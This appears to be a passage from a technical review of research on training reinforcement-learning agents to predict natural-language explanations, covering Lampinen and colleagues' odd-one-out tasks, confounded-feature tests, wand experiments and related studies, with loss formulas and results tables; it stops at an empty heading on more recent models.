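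The reward explanation clearly meets the definition because it relates the agent's choice and the objects in the room to the rule that a unique feature earns the reward. The property explanation is borderline. It describes the object the agent has approached, but it doesn't mention uniqueness and would be the same whichever dimension was relevant. Lampinen and colleagues count it as an explanation because it lists the properties that can matter in this task, though they acknowledge that the boundary is vague. The sentence about the red triangle would not be an explanation if the environment produced it at random in a room with no such object.

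A three-dimensional version gives the agent a first-person view and replaces shape with size. The agent often can't see all four objects at once, so it has to compare them from memory.

### How a sentence changes the policy

The agent's visual encoder, a convolutional network, turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers). Its memory, a four-layer transformer, combines this vector with earlier ones and with the previous reward to produce a new vector z. Several small networks, called heads, take z as input. The policy head chooses an action, the value head estimates future reward, and the language head generates a sentence.

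In explanation prediction, the agent has to predict the explanation and never receives it as an input. The training algorithm corrects the language head when the prediction is wrong. Because the explanation is never an input, the agent doesn't need one at test time.

The measure of error for the sentence is cross-entropy. If p_k is the probability that the language head gives to the k-th word of the correct sentence, the explanation loss and the total loss are:

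L_expl = −Σ_k log p_k

L = L_RL + 0.033 × L_expl

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which contains terms for the policy and the value estimate and a small bonus for varied actions. In the two-dimensional runs, the total loss also included a term for reconstructing the image. Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight of 0.033 to make the explanation loss about as large as the reinforcement learning losses early in training. The weight has to be small because the unweighted explanation loss starts out large. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a head that gives every word the same probability has a loss of log 1,000 = 6.9 per word. For the seven words of the property explanation above, the loss is 48, or 1.6 after weighting.

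The head can reduce much of this loss without any information about the object, by learning that every property explanation starts with "This is a" and that a colour, a texture, a shape and a position follow. If it then assigns equal probability to each option within an attribute (19 colours, 6 textures, 11 shapes and 4 positions), the remaining loss is log 19 + log 6 + log 11 + log 4 = 8.5. To reduce it further, the head needs a vector z that contains information about the object.

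Let θ stand for the weights of the encoder and the memory. Leaving out the reconstruction term, the gradient at one time step is:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L_RL/∂z + 0.033 × ∂L_expl/∂z) × ∂z/∂θ

The explanation affects the rest of the network through the second term in the brackets. Suppose the agent is next to object A and the language head does not yet predict the texture reliably.

1. The head gives "horizontal-striped" a probability of 1/6. The gradient pushes up the score of this word with a strength of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and pushes down the scores of the other five textures.
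2. This correction changes the weights of the language head. It also passes back through z to the memory and the encoder, which change so that striped and checkered objects produce more distinct vectors.
3. The policy head receives the same z. Only L_RL changes this head's own weights, so the explanation never directly makes an action more likely. But once z distinguishes the textures, the agent can more easily learn from the reward to choose the object with the odd texture.

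An agent trained on reward alone has to learn all this from a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of an attempt that can take 128 steps, and the reward doesn't indicate which dimension determined it. Explanation prediction should make texture more available to the policy without changing how predictive texture is. The explanation loss fell steeply before the agents mastered the task, which fits this account.

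The words served only as labels. Each colour, texture, shape and position had its own word, and the agent had to learn them all from scratch. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predicting non-word labels would probably work too, if the labels identified the same features.

### Success with and without explanations

In the two-dimensional task, agents trained with both types of explanation chose the right object in 91.3% of episodes, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without explanations. In the three-dimensional task, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, where guessing among the four objects would give 25%. Each figure is an average over five agents in the two-dimensional task or three in the three-dimensional task, and agents within a condition differed little. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both groups, so an unsuitable rate is unlikely to explain the gap. In three dimensions,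 they gave the agents without explanations a lower rate because their performance otherwise fell below chance.

Lampinen and colleagues broke down the two-dimensional results by the relevant dimension. Without explanations, agents fully learned the episodes in which position was relevant, partly learned those in which colour was relevant, and made little or no progress on shape and texture. This order of dimensions is similar to the one Hermann and Lampinen found in image-recognition networks. With explanations, agents learned all four dimensions. The overall score without explanations was 61.9%, close to the 62.5% that an agent would get by solving every position and colour episode and guessing in the others, if each dimension were relevant equally often.

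No features are confounded in this task. An agent that ignores shape and texture loses reward throughout training, so the reward favours the right rule, but the agent fails to find it. These results therefore show that explanations can help an agent learn a rule that the reward already determines. Testing whether they also help an agent choose between rules that earn equal reward requires the confounded version of the task.

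### Which properties of an explanation matter

Lampinen and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to find out why explanations helped. Most of these tests used the two-dimensional task and only two or three agents per altered condition, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

An explanation has to fit the situation to help the agent. Agents trained with sentences drawn at random from all those possible in any room did no better than agents trained without explanations. If a sentence has no connection with the room, nothing in z can help predict it. The language head does best by learning how common each word is, and the gradients it passes back to z carry no information about the objects. This result rules out the possibility that just any extra prediction task would have helped.

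Relevance to the agent's behaviour mattered less in the basic task. Some agents had to predict a random sentence that could occur in the current room on about 10% of steps, regardless of what they were doing. They eventually performed about as well as agents with ordinary explanations, but learned much more slowly. In the harder tasks with transformable objects, only agents whose explanations depended on their behaviour learned anything. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of relevance, because the sentences differed in timing as well as content.

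In two dimensions, agents could learn from either type of explanation alone, though they learned faster with both. In three dimensions, property explanations alone were about as good as both, while reward explanations alone helped less. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that describing an object when the agent encounters it helps the agent store the right features in memory. So an agent can benefit a great deal from sentences that never identify the relevant dimension, at least when the reward identifies it.

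#### Predicting the sentence or receiving it

Giving agents the explanations as inputs did not help. Agents that received an explanation and also had to predict it did worse than agents that only had to predict it, presumably because they could copy the sentence without learning about the objects. An agent can also ignore an input, whereas training corrects every wrong prediction.

This result may not hold for every kind of system. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on language tasks by Hase and Bansal, who found no improvement from explanations as targets but some from retrieving relevant explanations as inputs. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, compared several ways of using text to train robots. Their robot controllers started from models already trained on images and text, and learned by imitating recorded actions. The added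 text described things like the current subtask and the locations of objects, and the researchers tested these versions without it:

- In the version closest to Lampinen and colleagues' method, half of each training batch taught the model to produce the text and the other half to produce actions. This brought a small improvement on a simulated benchmark.
- Providing the text as context, without training the model to predict it, also brought a small improvement.
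- Training the model to produce the text first and then the action, with the text missing from some examples, worked best. It succeeded in about 90% of trials, as did a much slower model that wrote out its reasoning every time.

The best method in simulation trained the model both to predict the text and to use it when choosing an action. But on a real robot, this method did worse than training on the text first and on actions afterwards. Lampinen and colleagues had left a similar idea for future work, giving the agent the correct explanation as an input one step after it made its prediction.

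#### More information and more practice

An explanation contains much less information than the image. In the two-dimensional task, each image has 99 × 99 pixels with three colour values each, or 29,403 numbers, and the agents that scored 61.9% were trained to reconstruct all of them. Agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing the image still did well. Reconstruction weights every pixel equally, including those of the walls and floor, while a property explanation describes only four properties of the object next to the agent.

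Practice with the properties did not replace explanations either. In half of their episodes, some agents received an instruction such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. They learned to find the odd one out no better than agents without this practice, even when each task had its own policy head. The researchers found this surprising, and it does not fit easily with the account above, because the practice should also have taught the encoder to distinguish the properties. They suggest that explanations work better because the agent receives them while dealing with the objects in the task where those properties matter. The practice task also requires only one property at a time, whereas a property explanation requires all four.

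More recently, in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) examined what the text should contain. They trained agents on 60 grid-world puzzles with hidden goals and rules, and rewarded them only for success. A language head predicted a five-line description of the agent's position, its goal, its current subgoal, the effect of its last action and what it was carrying. As in the odd-one-out study, the researchers added the weighted prediction error to the reinforcement learning loss. Predicting the description helped most in the 15 puzzles of medium difficulty, where the agent had to make the goal object before reaching or picking it up. Agents that predicted the description did better in all 15 than agents trained on reward alone. Both groups succeeded in the easiest puzzles and failed in the hardest.

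Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the description. In one medium puzzle, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal earned an average reward of about 0.1, where the maximum is close to 1. Agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well, as did agents that predicted everything except the effect of the action. The versions that did well all included position, and removing only position made performance much worse. By the definition above, the lines about the goal come closest to an explanation, and a bare position resembles the silver oven. But an agent that knows its goal also has to know where it is. The researchers report this comparison for only a few puzzles, so it does not establish which information matters in general, but it suggests that the most useful text supplies whatever the agent has failed to learn from the reward, even if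 that is not the goal.

#### Tasks where explanations added nothing

Explanations also helped more when the features were harder to learn. When only position and colour were ever relevant in the odd-one-out task, agents learned just as quickly without explanations as with them. When only shape and texture were ever relevant, explanations sped up learning considerably, though agents without them made some progress. Agents without explanations made almost no progress on shape and texture when position and colour were sometimes relevant as well. The easier dimensions therefore seem to have held back learning of the harder ones, much as in gradient starvation.

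### An earlier experiment with a null result

Some signals that researchers call explanations have not helped agents. In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) studied a learner playing a two-player arithmetic game against a program that planned a few moves ahead. The program could demonstrate good moves in randomly chosen situations. It could also explain its move by comparing it with up to three alternatives and giving the difference in reward for each. In words, such an explanation would be "I am doing this because doing that would have earned three points less".

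The learner calculated the reward for an alternative move by adding the difference in reward between the two moves to the reward for the actual move. If the program's move earned 2 points and an alternative would have earned 3 fewer, the learner recorded −1 for the alternative and updated its estimates as if it had made that move itself. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions (no help, demonstrations, explanations, or both) and gave the learner a total of 100,000 examples in each trial.

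The researchers had predicted that learners given both demonstrations and explanations would learn fastest, but they reported that adding explanations to demonstrations brought no improvement. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as finding no benefit, which is slightly too strong, since learners given only explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these explanations failed because they did not relate to the abstract structure of the task. A reward difference applies to one move in one situation and doesn't identify a feature that would matter in another. The explanations may also have failed because of the type of learner, which kept a table with a separate value for each move in each situation. What it learned about one entry did not change how it represented the others. The entries shared no representation that an explanation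 could change, even if the explanation named the relevant attribute.

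## The test with perfectly confounded features

In the ordinary odd-one-out task, the reward already favours the right rule. Lampinen and colleagues also built a version in which the reward favours no dimension over another, to test whether explanations can determine which dimension the agent uses.

### Training rooms and test rooms

The confounded task uses the same two-dimensional room with four objects. In training, the target has a unique colour, a unique shape and a unique texture, and the other three objects match one another in all three respects. The agent earns its reward by walking onto the target. In the test, three of the objects are each unique in one dimension, and the fourth has no unique feature. For example:

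| Object | Training room | Test room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green striped triangle (target) | green checkered tee (unique colour) |
| 2 | red checkered tee | red checkered triangle (unique shape) |
| 3 | red checkered tee | red striped tee (unique texture) |
| 4 | red checkered tee | red checkered tee (nothing unique) |

In the test room, as in the training room, three objects match and one differs on each dimension except position. But in the test room, the odd one out is a different object for each dimension, so the agent's choice shows which dimension it uses. All four objects always have the same type of position, such as in a corner, so position, the easiest dimension in the ordinary task, never competes with the other three.

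The researchers trained three agents in each of four conditions. In one condition, the agents had no explanations. In the other three, they learned to predict property and reward explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture, depending on the condition. In the texture condition, the property explanation gave the texture of the object next to the agent. If the agent chose the target in the training room above, the reward explanation would be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The target is also unique in colour and shape, so the corresponding explanations in the other two conditions would be true as well.

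### What the agents chose

The table shows how often agents chose the object that was unique in each dimension, with the standard deviation across the three agents.

| Dimension | Without explanations | With explanations naming this dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 95.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 87.5% ± 2.9 |
| Texture | 15.4% ± 6.7 | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

Each condition had only three agents, but the effect is large. Explanations raised the figure for texture by 70.8 percentage points and for shape by 63.3, in each case more than eight times the larger standard deviation. Agents trained with shape explanations could have chosen the uniquely coloured object in at most 12.5% of tests, compared with 55.4% for agents without explanations. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the apparent preference for shape over texture among agents without explanations.

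The agents without explanations had learned to look for an object that was unique in some way, not just to prefer colour. Their three figures add up to 95.0%, whereas choosing among the four objects at random would give 75%. The standard deviation for colour is so small that each of the three agents must have chosen the object with the odd colour in only slightly more than half of the tests, so none had settled on a single dimension. Perhaps they went to whichever object looked most different overall, which would often be the one with the odd colour, but not when the two colours were similar. Testing this would require breaking the choices down by colour pair.

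### The same test with agents that only imitate

An agent that learns by trial and error partly determines its own training data. If explanations about shape make it approach different objects, its experiences will also differ, which could contribute to the result. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, removed this possibility by training agents to imitate an expert, a hand-written program that solves the task, without acting themselves. The agents learned to give a high probability to the expert's actions and, as before, to predict explanations.

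The expert walks to the same target whichever dimension it uses, so its actions are as uninformative as the reward in the original experiment. In the deconfounded test, the imitators consistently chose by the dimension named in their explanations, a generalisation that Lampinen and colleagues describe as nearly perfect. The effect therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or on the agent gathering its own data. The experiment is not an independent replication, however, because four of the five researchers had worked on the original study and they used the same environment.

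### From a sentence about shape to a choice by shape

The reasoning that connects predicting sentences to choosing objects has four steps, here with shape as the named dimension:

1. In training, an agent earns the same reward whether it chooses by colour, shape or texture.
2. To predict sentences about shape, the network has to represent shape in the vector z, the output of its memory.
3. The policy head receives the same z, and training leads it to use whichever sufficient feature it can most easily extract from z.
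4. The policy therefore chooses by shape.

The claim about reward is true by construction, because the target is unique in all three dimensions at once.

#### What the network must represent

The claim that the network has to represent shape depends on the features' values recombining from one episode to the next, which Lampinen and colleagues mention in a footnote. The object with a unique colour always has a unique shape and texture too, but a triangle may be green and striped in one room and lavender and checkered in another. The available colours, shapes and textures allow 1,254 combinations. A network that predicted the word "triangle" from an object's colour would usually be wrong, so it has to learn to recognise the shape.

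If every triangle were green and every green object a triangle, the network could predict "triangle" from colour alone, and the explanations would no longer separate the two features. CoinRun is closer to this case. If its designers had added the explanation "Correct because you reached the coin", the network could have learned to predict the whole sentence from the wall beside the coin. For explanations to help, the training data must include situations where the features vary independently, even if the reward never distinguishes between them.

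Predicting the explanations also requires less of the network than their wording suggests. In the texture condition, the reward explanation contains the word "uniquely", but the agent can predict the explanation without comparing any objects. Its memory receives the previous reward as an input, which is enough to predict "Correct" or "Incorrect". The template supplies most of the other words, leaving only the texture of the chosen object to predict. This would not work in the ordinary task, where the agent also has to work out which dimension is relevant. The explanations thus require the network to represent texture and remember it briefly after the choice, but the agent still has to learn from the reward to look for something unique.

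#### What the policy uses

A feature can be present in z without affecting the agent's choices. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) demonstrated the difference in a game with five rooms. Four of the rooms each contained a duck with a hidden tag, such as "dax" or "kleeg", and the agent earned a reward for reaching the duck with the requested tag. The tags usually stayed the same from one trial to the next, so remembering them helped the agent earn rewards. The agent also learned to report which room it believed each tag was in.

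The agent's reports generally agreed with where it went next. To test whether the reports influenced its behaviour, the researchers replaced them with false ones and recorded whether the agent went to the room named in the false report. With an ordinary language or classification head, the replacement could have no effect because the agent doesn't take the report as an input. Feeding the report back into the agent made only a tiny difference because its memory already held the same information. The false reports substantially influenced the agent only after training in which it sometimes had to rely on the report instead of its memory.

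Changing the sentence produced by the language head in the odd-one-out agents at test time would not change the agent's choice, and a correct sentence about shape does not show that the agent is choosing by shape. An agent trained with shape explanations has never learned to predict colour words, so it would presumably still mention shape even in tests where it chooses another object. The evidence that the policy uses the dimension named in the explanations comes from the deconfounded test.

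The remaining claim is that the policy uses this dimension because it is the easiest to extract. Hermann and Lampinen found that image classifiers do this when two features predict the label equally well. The earlier calculation, in which the colour signal had a strength of 3 and the shape signal a strength of 1, illustrates what explanations might change. Suppose that predicting sentences about shape increases the strength of the shape signal to 6. The contributions grow in proportion to the squares of the strengths, 36 to 9, so shape contributes 4 and colour 1 to the final score of 5. When they conflict, the model favours shape by 4 − 1 = 3 and gives shape's answer a probability of 0.95. If the shape signal had risen only to 3, the two contributions would have cancelled out. On this account, explanations have to make shape easier to use than colour, not just improve its representation.

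Other work suggests that they might not always manage this. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks trained to compute several features represent some more strongly than others, even after learning all of them. Features learned earlier have an advantage, which should help the named dimension, because agents in the ordinary task learned to predict explanations well before they mastered the task. Simpler features also have an advantage, which should favour colour. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that networks trained to recognise both an easy and a hard feature had representations most similar to those of networks that used only the easy one.

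The results fit this mixed picture, since explanations were enough to make every dimension dominant, but agents followed those about colour more reliably than those about shape or texture. A direct test would measure how easily a simple classifier could recover each dimension from z in all four conditions, and then remove the named dimension from z to see whether the agent's choices changed. The imitators would suit this test because their policy head is a single linear layer. It can only take weighted sums of the numbers in z, so the rest of the network must already have made any comparison between objects.

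### Learning what matters, or seeing it more easily

The result has two possible readings. On the relevance reading, the agent has learned from the explanations that reward depends on shape. On the availability reading, the explanations have only made shape easier to extract, and the agent uses it for that reason, just as it would otherwise have used colour.

Lampinen and colleagues emphasise that the agents had "no direct cues linking the reward to that dimension". This is correct for the reward itself, but the reward explanation contains such a link in its wording, since it begins with "Correct because" and then names one feature. The agents started without any knowledge of language, so they could not have understood this at first. Whether they learned to make use of it is the question that separates the two readings. Three changes to the training would help to answer it:

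| Training with shape as the named dimension | Prediction if relevance is what counts | Prediction if availability is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Property explanations only | Mostly colour, as without explanations | Mostly shape |
| Sentences about shape only in rooms without rewards | Mostly colour | Mostly shape |
| Property explanations name all three dimensions, reward explanations only shape | Mostly shape | Less shape and more colour than in the original experiment |

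Lampinen and colleagues compared the two types of explanation in other versions of the task, but not in the confounded one. In the ordinary task, agents could learn from property explanations alone, which favours the availability reading. In the confounded task, agents could predict the reward explanations from the chosen object's feature and the previous reward, which also favours this reading. Training did not penalise agents for failing to connect the feature and the reward.

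Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) ran the closest existing experiment to one using sentences with no link to rewards, in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. Their agents uncovered tiles on a four-by-four board, gaining points for red tiles and losing points for white ones. Some boards came from people's ideas of simple patterns. A neural network that had learned the statistics of those patterns generated the others, so the two sets were similar in features such as the number of red tiles. People did better on the human boards, but agents trained on human boards with reward alone did better on the machine-made ones.

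The researchers then trained agents both to play and to predict a numerical encoding of a description of the hidden board. The descriptions did not indicate which move to make. Agents trained with descriptions written by people, who used phrases such as "U shape", improved on the human boards and became worse on the machine-made ones. A second set of descriptions listed the row and column of every red tile, which was enough to reproduce the board. Agents trained with these improved on both types of board but still did better on the machine-made ones.

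Descriptions can therefore change which patterns an agent relies on without identifying any choice as correct, as the availability reading predicts. But the boards did not test confounded features, and the descriptions also contained information about where the rewards were, because they described the hidden red tiles.

Property practice did not help agents in the ordinary odd-one-out task, which is hard to explain on the availability reading. Repeating that comparison in the confounded task would test the reading further. If agents that practised choosing by shape still preferred colour in the deconfounded test, availability alone could not account for the effect of explanations.

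The availability reading is better supported on present evidence, because it relies only on mechanisms that researchers have observed in other networks. The difference could matter in practice when shapes are hard to make out. An agent that uses shape because it is easy to extract might then go back to colour, while an agent that had learned to disregard colour would make random errors or stop.

### A false explanation should work equally well

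All the conditions with explanations used the same training rooms and rewards, and Lampinen and colleagues could get the agent to favour any of the three dimensions by changing only the explanations. If a designer wants an agent to choose by colour but writes explanations about texture by mistake, the training is the same as in the texture condition, so the agent should choose by texture in about 86% of deconfounded tests. It would also earn full reward in training, so neither the agent nor the designer could detect the mistake from the reward.

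This is consistent with the finding that random sentences are useless, because a sentence that correctly describes the target's texture still fits the objects in the room, even if texture is the wrong attribute. Training measures whether the agent predicts the sentence, but it can't measure whether the sentence names the attribute the designer intended.

It would be misleading, then, to say that the agents discovered the cause of the reward. Lampinen and colleagues use causal language for this experiment, which is justified in the sense that explanations can pass on causal knowledge that someone else already has. But the confounded training contained no fact about which dimension caused the reward. The rewards were consistent with more than one rule, and the explanations specified one. If some training episodes did separate the rules, an agent that followed a false explanation would earn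 less reward in those episodes, and the reward and the explanation would favor different rules.

### How far the result extends

A program generated the sentences in these experiments, and their wording never varied. People would describe the same object in different ways, make mistakes and sometimes mention several features at once. The agents also needed a very large number of examples. They had to predict the reward explanation at each of up to 16 steps after every choice, although a single step worked almost as well in a follow-up experiment on the two-dimensional task. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people can learn from one explanation because they already know the language, whereas these agents had to learn the words and the task together through many repetitions.

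The world was also small, with four objects in one room and three competing dimensions. Test rooms used the same kinds of features as training rooms, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would rely on shape when the shapes were unfamiliar. It also did not test whether explanations about texture could overcome a preference for position.

Experiments with explanations written by people have produced much weaker effects. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained language models with 140 million to 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, certain words are associated with particular answers; "sleeping", for instance, tends to occur in contradictions. They compared models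 trained to give only the answer with models trained to add a person's explanation after it, and tested both on cases in which such words suggested the wrong answer.

For one of the larger models, trained on 1,000 examples, explanations raised accuracy on these difficult cases from 73.8% to about 75.9%. Shuffling the explanations so that they no longer matched the examples lowered accuracy to about 71.3%, though with considerable uncertainty. With more training data, explanations tended to make models rely more on the misleading words. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. In a second task, on common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer was right helped slightly on the difficult questions, but explaining why the other answers were wrong reduced accuracy.

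These results suggest that not every explanation will steer every model away from a shortcut. They are not a failed replication, because the explanations had a different kind of content. One explanation was that a family cannot be playing in the tide and sitting down to dinner at the same time. This justifies the answer in one case, but it doesn't name a feature dimension that applies to all cases or distinguish the right rule from the shortcut. The correlations were also imperfect, so the correct answers in training already provided some evidence against the shortcut.

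In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) later gave an odd-one-out test to three models that had already learned the words. They showed the models sets of objects in which one had an odd colour and another an odd shape, and asked which was the odd one out. They did not train the models or give them explanations. Across this and two related tasks, the models tended to favour shape over colour, whereas the earlier odd-one-out agents tended to favour colour.

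When the researchers described the objects in text, the models leaned towards whichever feature came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint about importance, since people often mention the most useful feature first. An agent that starts without any language cannot make that inference, so the confounded odd-one-out result may come from a different mechanism than the one in language models.

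## Being told the relevant attribute and finding it by experiment

A learner can identify the relevant attribute by being told what it is or by running an experiment. In the confounded odd-one-out task, the agents could not experiment because every training target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. An agent that could make an object unique in colour alone, and then see whether choosing it earns a reward, could find out whether colour matters without an explanation.

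### Belief on someone's word

A learner that understands an explanation can treat it as testimony, which is evidence whose weight depends on the speaker's reliability. Bayes' rule gives the resulting belief, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(dimension | rewards, explanation) ∝ P(rewards | dimension) × P(explanation | dimension) × P(dimension)

The last factor is the prior, the learner's belief before any evidence. If training is perfectly confounded, every dimension would have produced the same rewards, so P(rewards | dimension) is the same for all of them and cancels out. The learner's conclusion then depends only on the prior and the explanation.

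The numbers in this example are invented. A learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that colour is the relevant attribute, 0.2 for shape and 0.2 for texture. An explainer names the right attribute 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. The explainer says "shape".

| Dimension | Prior | Chance of hearing "shape" if this dimension is relevant | Belief after the explanation | Belief after one further observation |
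|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Shape | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Texture | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The learner is 18 times as likely to hear "shape" when shape is the relevant attribute as when colour is, so hearing it changes the odds from 3 to 1 in favour of colour to 6 to 1 in favour of shape.

The last column adds an observation that does separate the dimensions, in which the learner chooses an object that is unique only in colour and is rewarded. Suppose this choice is always rewarded if colour is relevant, and is rewarded by mistake one time in 20 if it isn't. The observation then favours colour by 20 to 1, which outweighs the 6 to 1 odds for shape. If the explainer were right 99% of the time, the odds for shape after the explanation would be 66 to 1, and the observation would still leave shape ahead by 3.3 to 1.

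Hearing the same explanation again does not multiply the odds by 18 each time, because a designer who is wrong about the dimension will be wrong in every room. The odd-one-out agents' training did not account for reliability, since the explanation loss treats every sentence as correct. The calculation describes what a learner ought to conclude, and there is no evidence that those agents performed a similar one.

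### People who receive both explanations and observations

*Show and tell* (Nam, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) compared people with a model that applies Bayes' rule to both kinds of evidence. The participants, 156 adults in the United States, had to work out the wiring of a device with three lights, A, B and C. A light came on by itself half the time if it had no incoming connection and 10% of the time otherwise. Each connection from an active light worked 90% of the time.

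Watching the lights reveals little about the direction of a connection. Suppose A and B are both on and C is unconnected. The chance of seeing both on is 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455 whether A activates B or B activates A. The sentence "B activated because A activated" rules out the possibility that B activates A. A robot supplied sentences like this one, which were always true but not always informative.

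There are 25 possible wirings. The model starts with equal belief in each wiring d and updates it after every observation o and explanation x:

P(d | o, x) ∝ P(d) × Σ_e P(x | e) × P(e | d)

Here e is a complete account of what happened, including which connections worked. The sum covers every e consistent with both the lights and the sentence.

Participants saw ten events from each of six devices. One group saw only the lights, another received only explanations, and a third received both. For each pair of lights, they had to say whether there was a connection and in which direction, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The researchers estimated these accuracies after ten events:

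- 43.6% with observations only, no better than at the start
- 70.6% with explanations only
- 66.7% with both

The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The model, by contrast, did better with both kinds of evidence than with explanations alone. For 48 of the 53 people who received both, a version of the model that ignored the lights fitted their answers better than the full version. They seem to have relied on the explanations and made little use of what they saw.

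The instructions had told them that the robot was always truthful, so this reduced their accuracy somewhat but could not badly mislead them. With an explainer who is right 90% of the time, the same habit would make them miss the observation that reverses the conclusion, though Nam and colleagues did not test this. The explanations in their study also contained information about the order of events, which the lights did not, so part of the advantage may come from timing.

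People also read more into the explanations than the words justified. After a sentence such as "B activated, but not because C activated", the model assigned about equal probability to there being no connection between B and C and to a connection from B to C, whereas participants generally favoured no connection.

### Finding the relevant dimension with a wand

Lampinen and colleagues built another version of the odd-one-out task in which the agent cannot directly observe which dimension (colour, shape or texture) is relevant and has to find it by experiment. The relevant dimension stays the same for all four trials of an episode but changes from one episode to the next.

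In the first three trials, no object is unique. The agent has a magic wand that can change the colour, shape or texture of one adjacent object per trial. It must use the wand to create an odd one out, then choose that object and see whether it gives a reward. On easy levels all the objects match, so the agent can turn one of four red objects green and choose it. On hard levels the features come in pairs. If there are two red and two green objects, turning a red one green leaves the other as the only red one, and the agent has to choose that one.

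The fourth trial is the deconfounded test described earlier, without the wand. A correct choice earns 10 points, compared with 1 point in each earlier trial. An agent that tests colour, shape and texture in that order, and sticks with the first one that earns a point, scores 13 if colour is relevant, 12 if shape is and 11 if texture is. An agent that picks a dimension at random in every trial averages 4.3 points.

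These experiments are much more informative than testimony. If the reward is reliable and the priors are those used in the calculation above, one unrewarded test of colour lowers the probability that colour is the relevant attribute from 0.6 to zero and raises the probabilities for shape and texture to 0.5 each. A second test, of either shape or texture, then identifies the relevant attribute.

| Level | Trained with explanations | Trained without explanations |
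|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.9% ± 0.3 | 24.0% ± 0.6 |
| Hard | 90.5% ± 1.6 | 24.6% ± 1.2 |

These are average success rates for four agents per condition, with standard deviations. Choosing at random among the four objects in the final trial would give 25%, and choosing at random among the three with a unique attribute would give 33%. The agents without explanations had apparently not even learned to avoid the object with no unique attribute, although the reward alone contained enough information to learn the task.

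As before, the agents received no explanations at test time. In the confounded task, the explanations during training had determined which dimension the agents used. With the wand, the agents don't know the relevant dimension at the start of a new episode and have to find it from the rewards. The explanations had helped them learn how to do that.

#### Why property explanations were not enough

On the hard levels, agents trained with property explanations alone learned nothing. Agents trained with reward explanations alone made some progress, and only agents trained with both types learned the task fully in the available training time. There were only two agents for each single type, but the results clearly differ from those on the basic two-dimensional task, where either type alone was enough.

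Lampinen and colleagues suggest that reward explanations convey much more directly how a transformation relates to the final reward. Their wording in this task supports this, because they name the relevant dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares".

To predict the word "shape", the agent must use the results of its own experiments. If it has tested colour without success, the best prediction gives "shape" and "texture" a probability of one half each. If it then tests shape and that also fails, it can predict "texture" with certainty, but only if it remembers both results. To predict the explanations well, the network must therefore represent which dimensions it has ruled out, and the policy needs the same information for the final choice.

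The confounded task required no such inference across trials. Making colours, shapes and textures easier to extract is not enough in the wand task, because the network also has to represent which of them determines the reward.

### Learning to experiment by watching

The agents with the wand learned by acting. In later work on imitation, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment from recordings of an expert. They argue that it can if the expert first intervenes on every variable in turn and then uses the results to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy, and an agent that copies it in a new situation will gather the information it needs for the second stage.

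They tested this with five numerical variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The connections and their strengths changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to set variables high or low and watch the effects, then had to make a named variable as large as possible. In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended most strongly on D or on a chain through D.

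The imitators earned close to the maximum reward in these tests. Their choices matched the expert's more often than they matched simpler strategies, such as changing the variable that correlated most strongly with the goal. When the researchers replaced the experiments with plain observation of the variables, in both training and testing, performance fell sharply. The recordings in the main experiment covered 1,277 different patterns of connections. The agents generalised less well when the recordings covered 428 patterns, and generalised poorly with 195.

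Agents trained by imitation also learned the wand task. After training on rooms where at most two dimensions had the hard arrangement, they could handle rooms where all three did. Predicting explanations again made a large difference, even though the agents were copying an expert that could already experiment.

### Language models that choose their own tests

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the wand task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete example episodes. The relevant dimension in these examples was always one of the same two, for instance colour or shape, while in the test episode it was the third, texture. The model had to choose which object to change, which feature to change and, in the last trial, which of three objects to take.

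Chinchilla succeeded with the held-out dimension only when the examples in the prompt included explanations, step-by-step reasoning or both, and it was most reliable with both. An explanation after a failed experiment might be "The rewarding dimension must not be color". In the test episode, the model wrote its own explanations and reasoning at the same points. When the examples included neither, it had some success with the two dimensions they covered but did not generalise to the third.

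Explanations given as input had not helped the odd-one-out agents. Chinchilla also received explanations as input, but it had already learned the words. It also had to write a conclusion after each experiment, and that conclusion stayed in its context for the final choice.

The result depended on careful prompting. For each condition, the researchers drew ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar dimensions. The expert in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture every time, in that order. When the expert instead stopped as soon as an experiment succeeded, Chinchilla did much worse with texture held out. In those examples, the expert never failed two experiments in a row and never tested texture.

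#### More recent models

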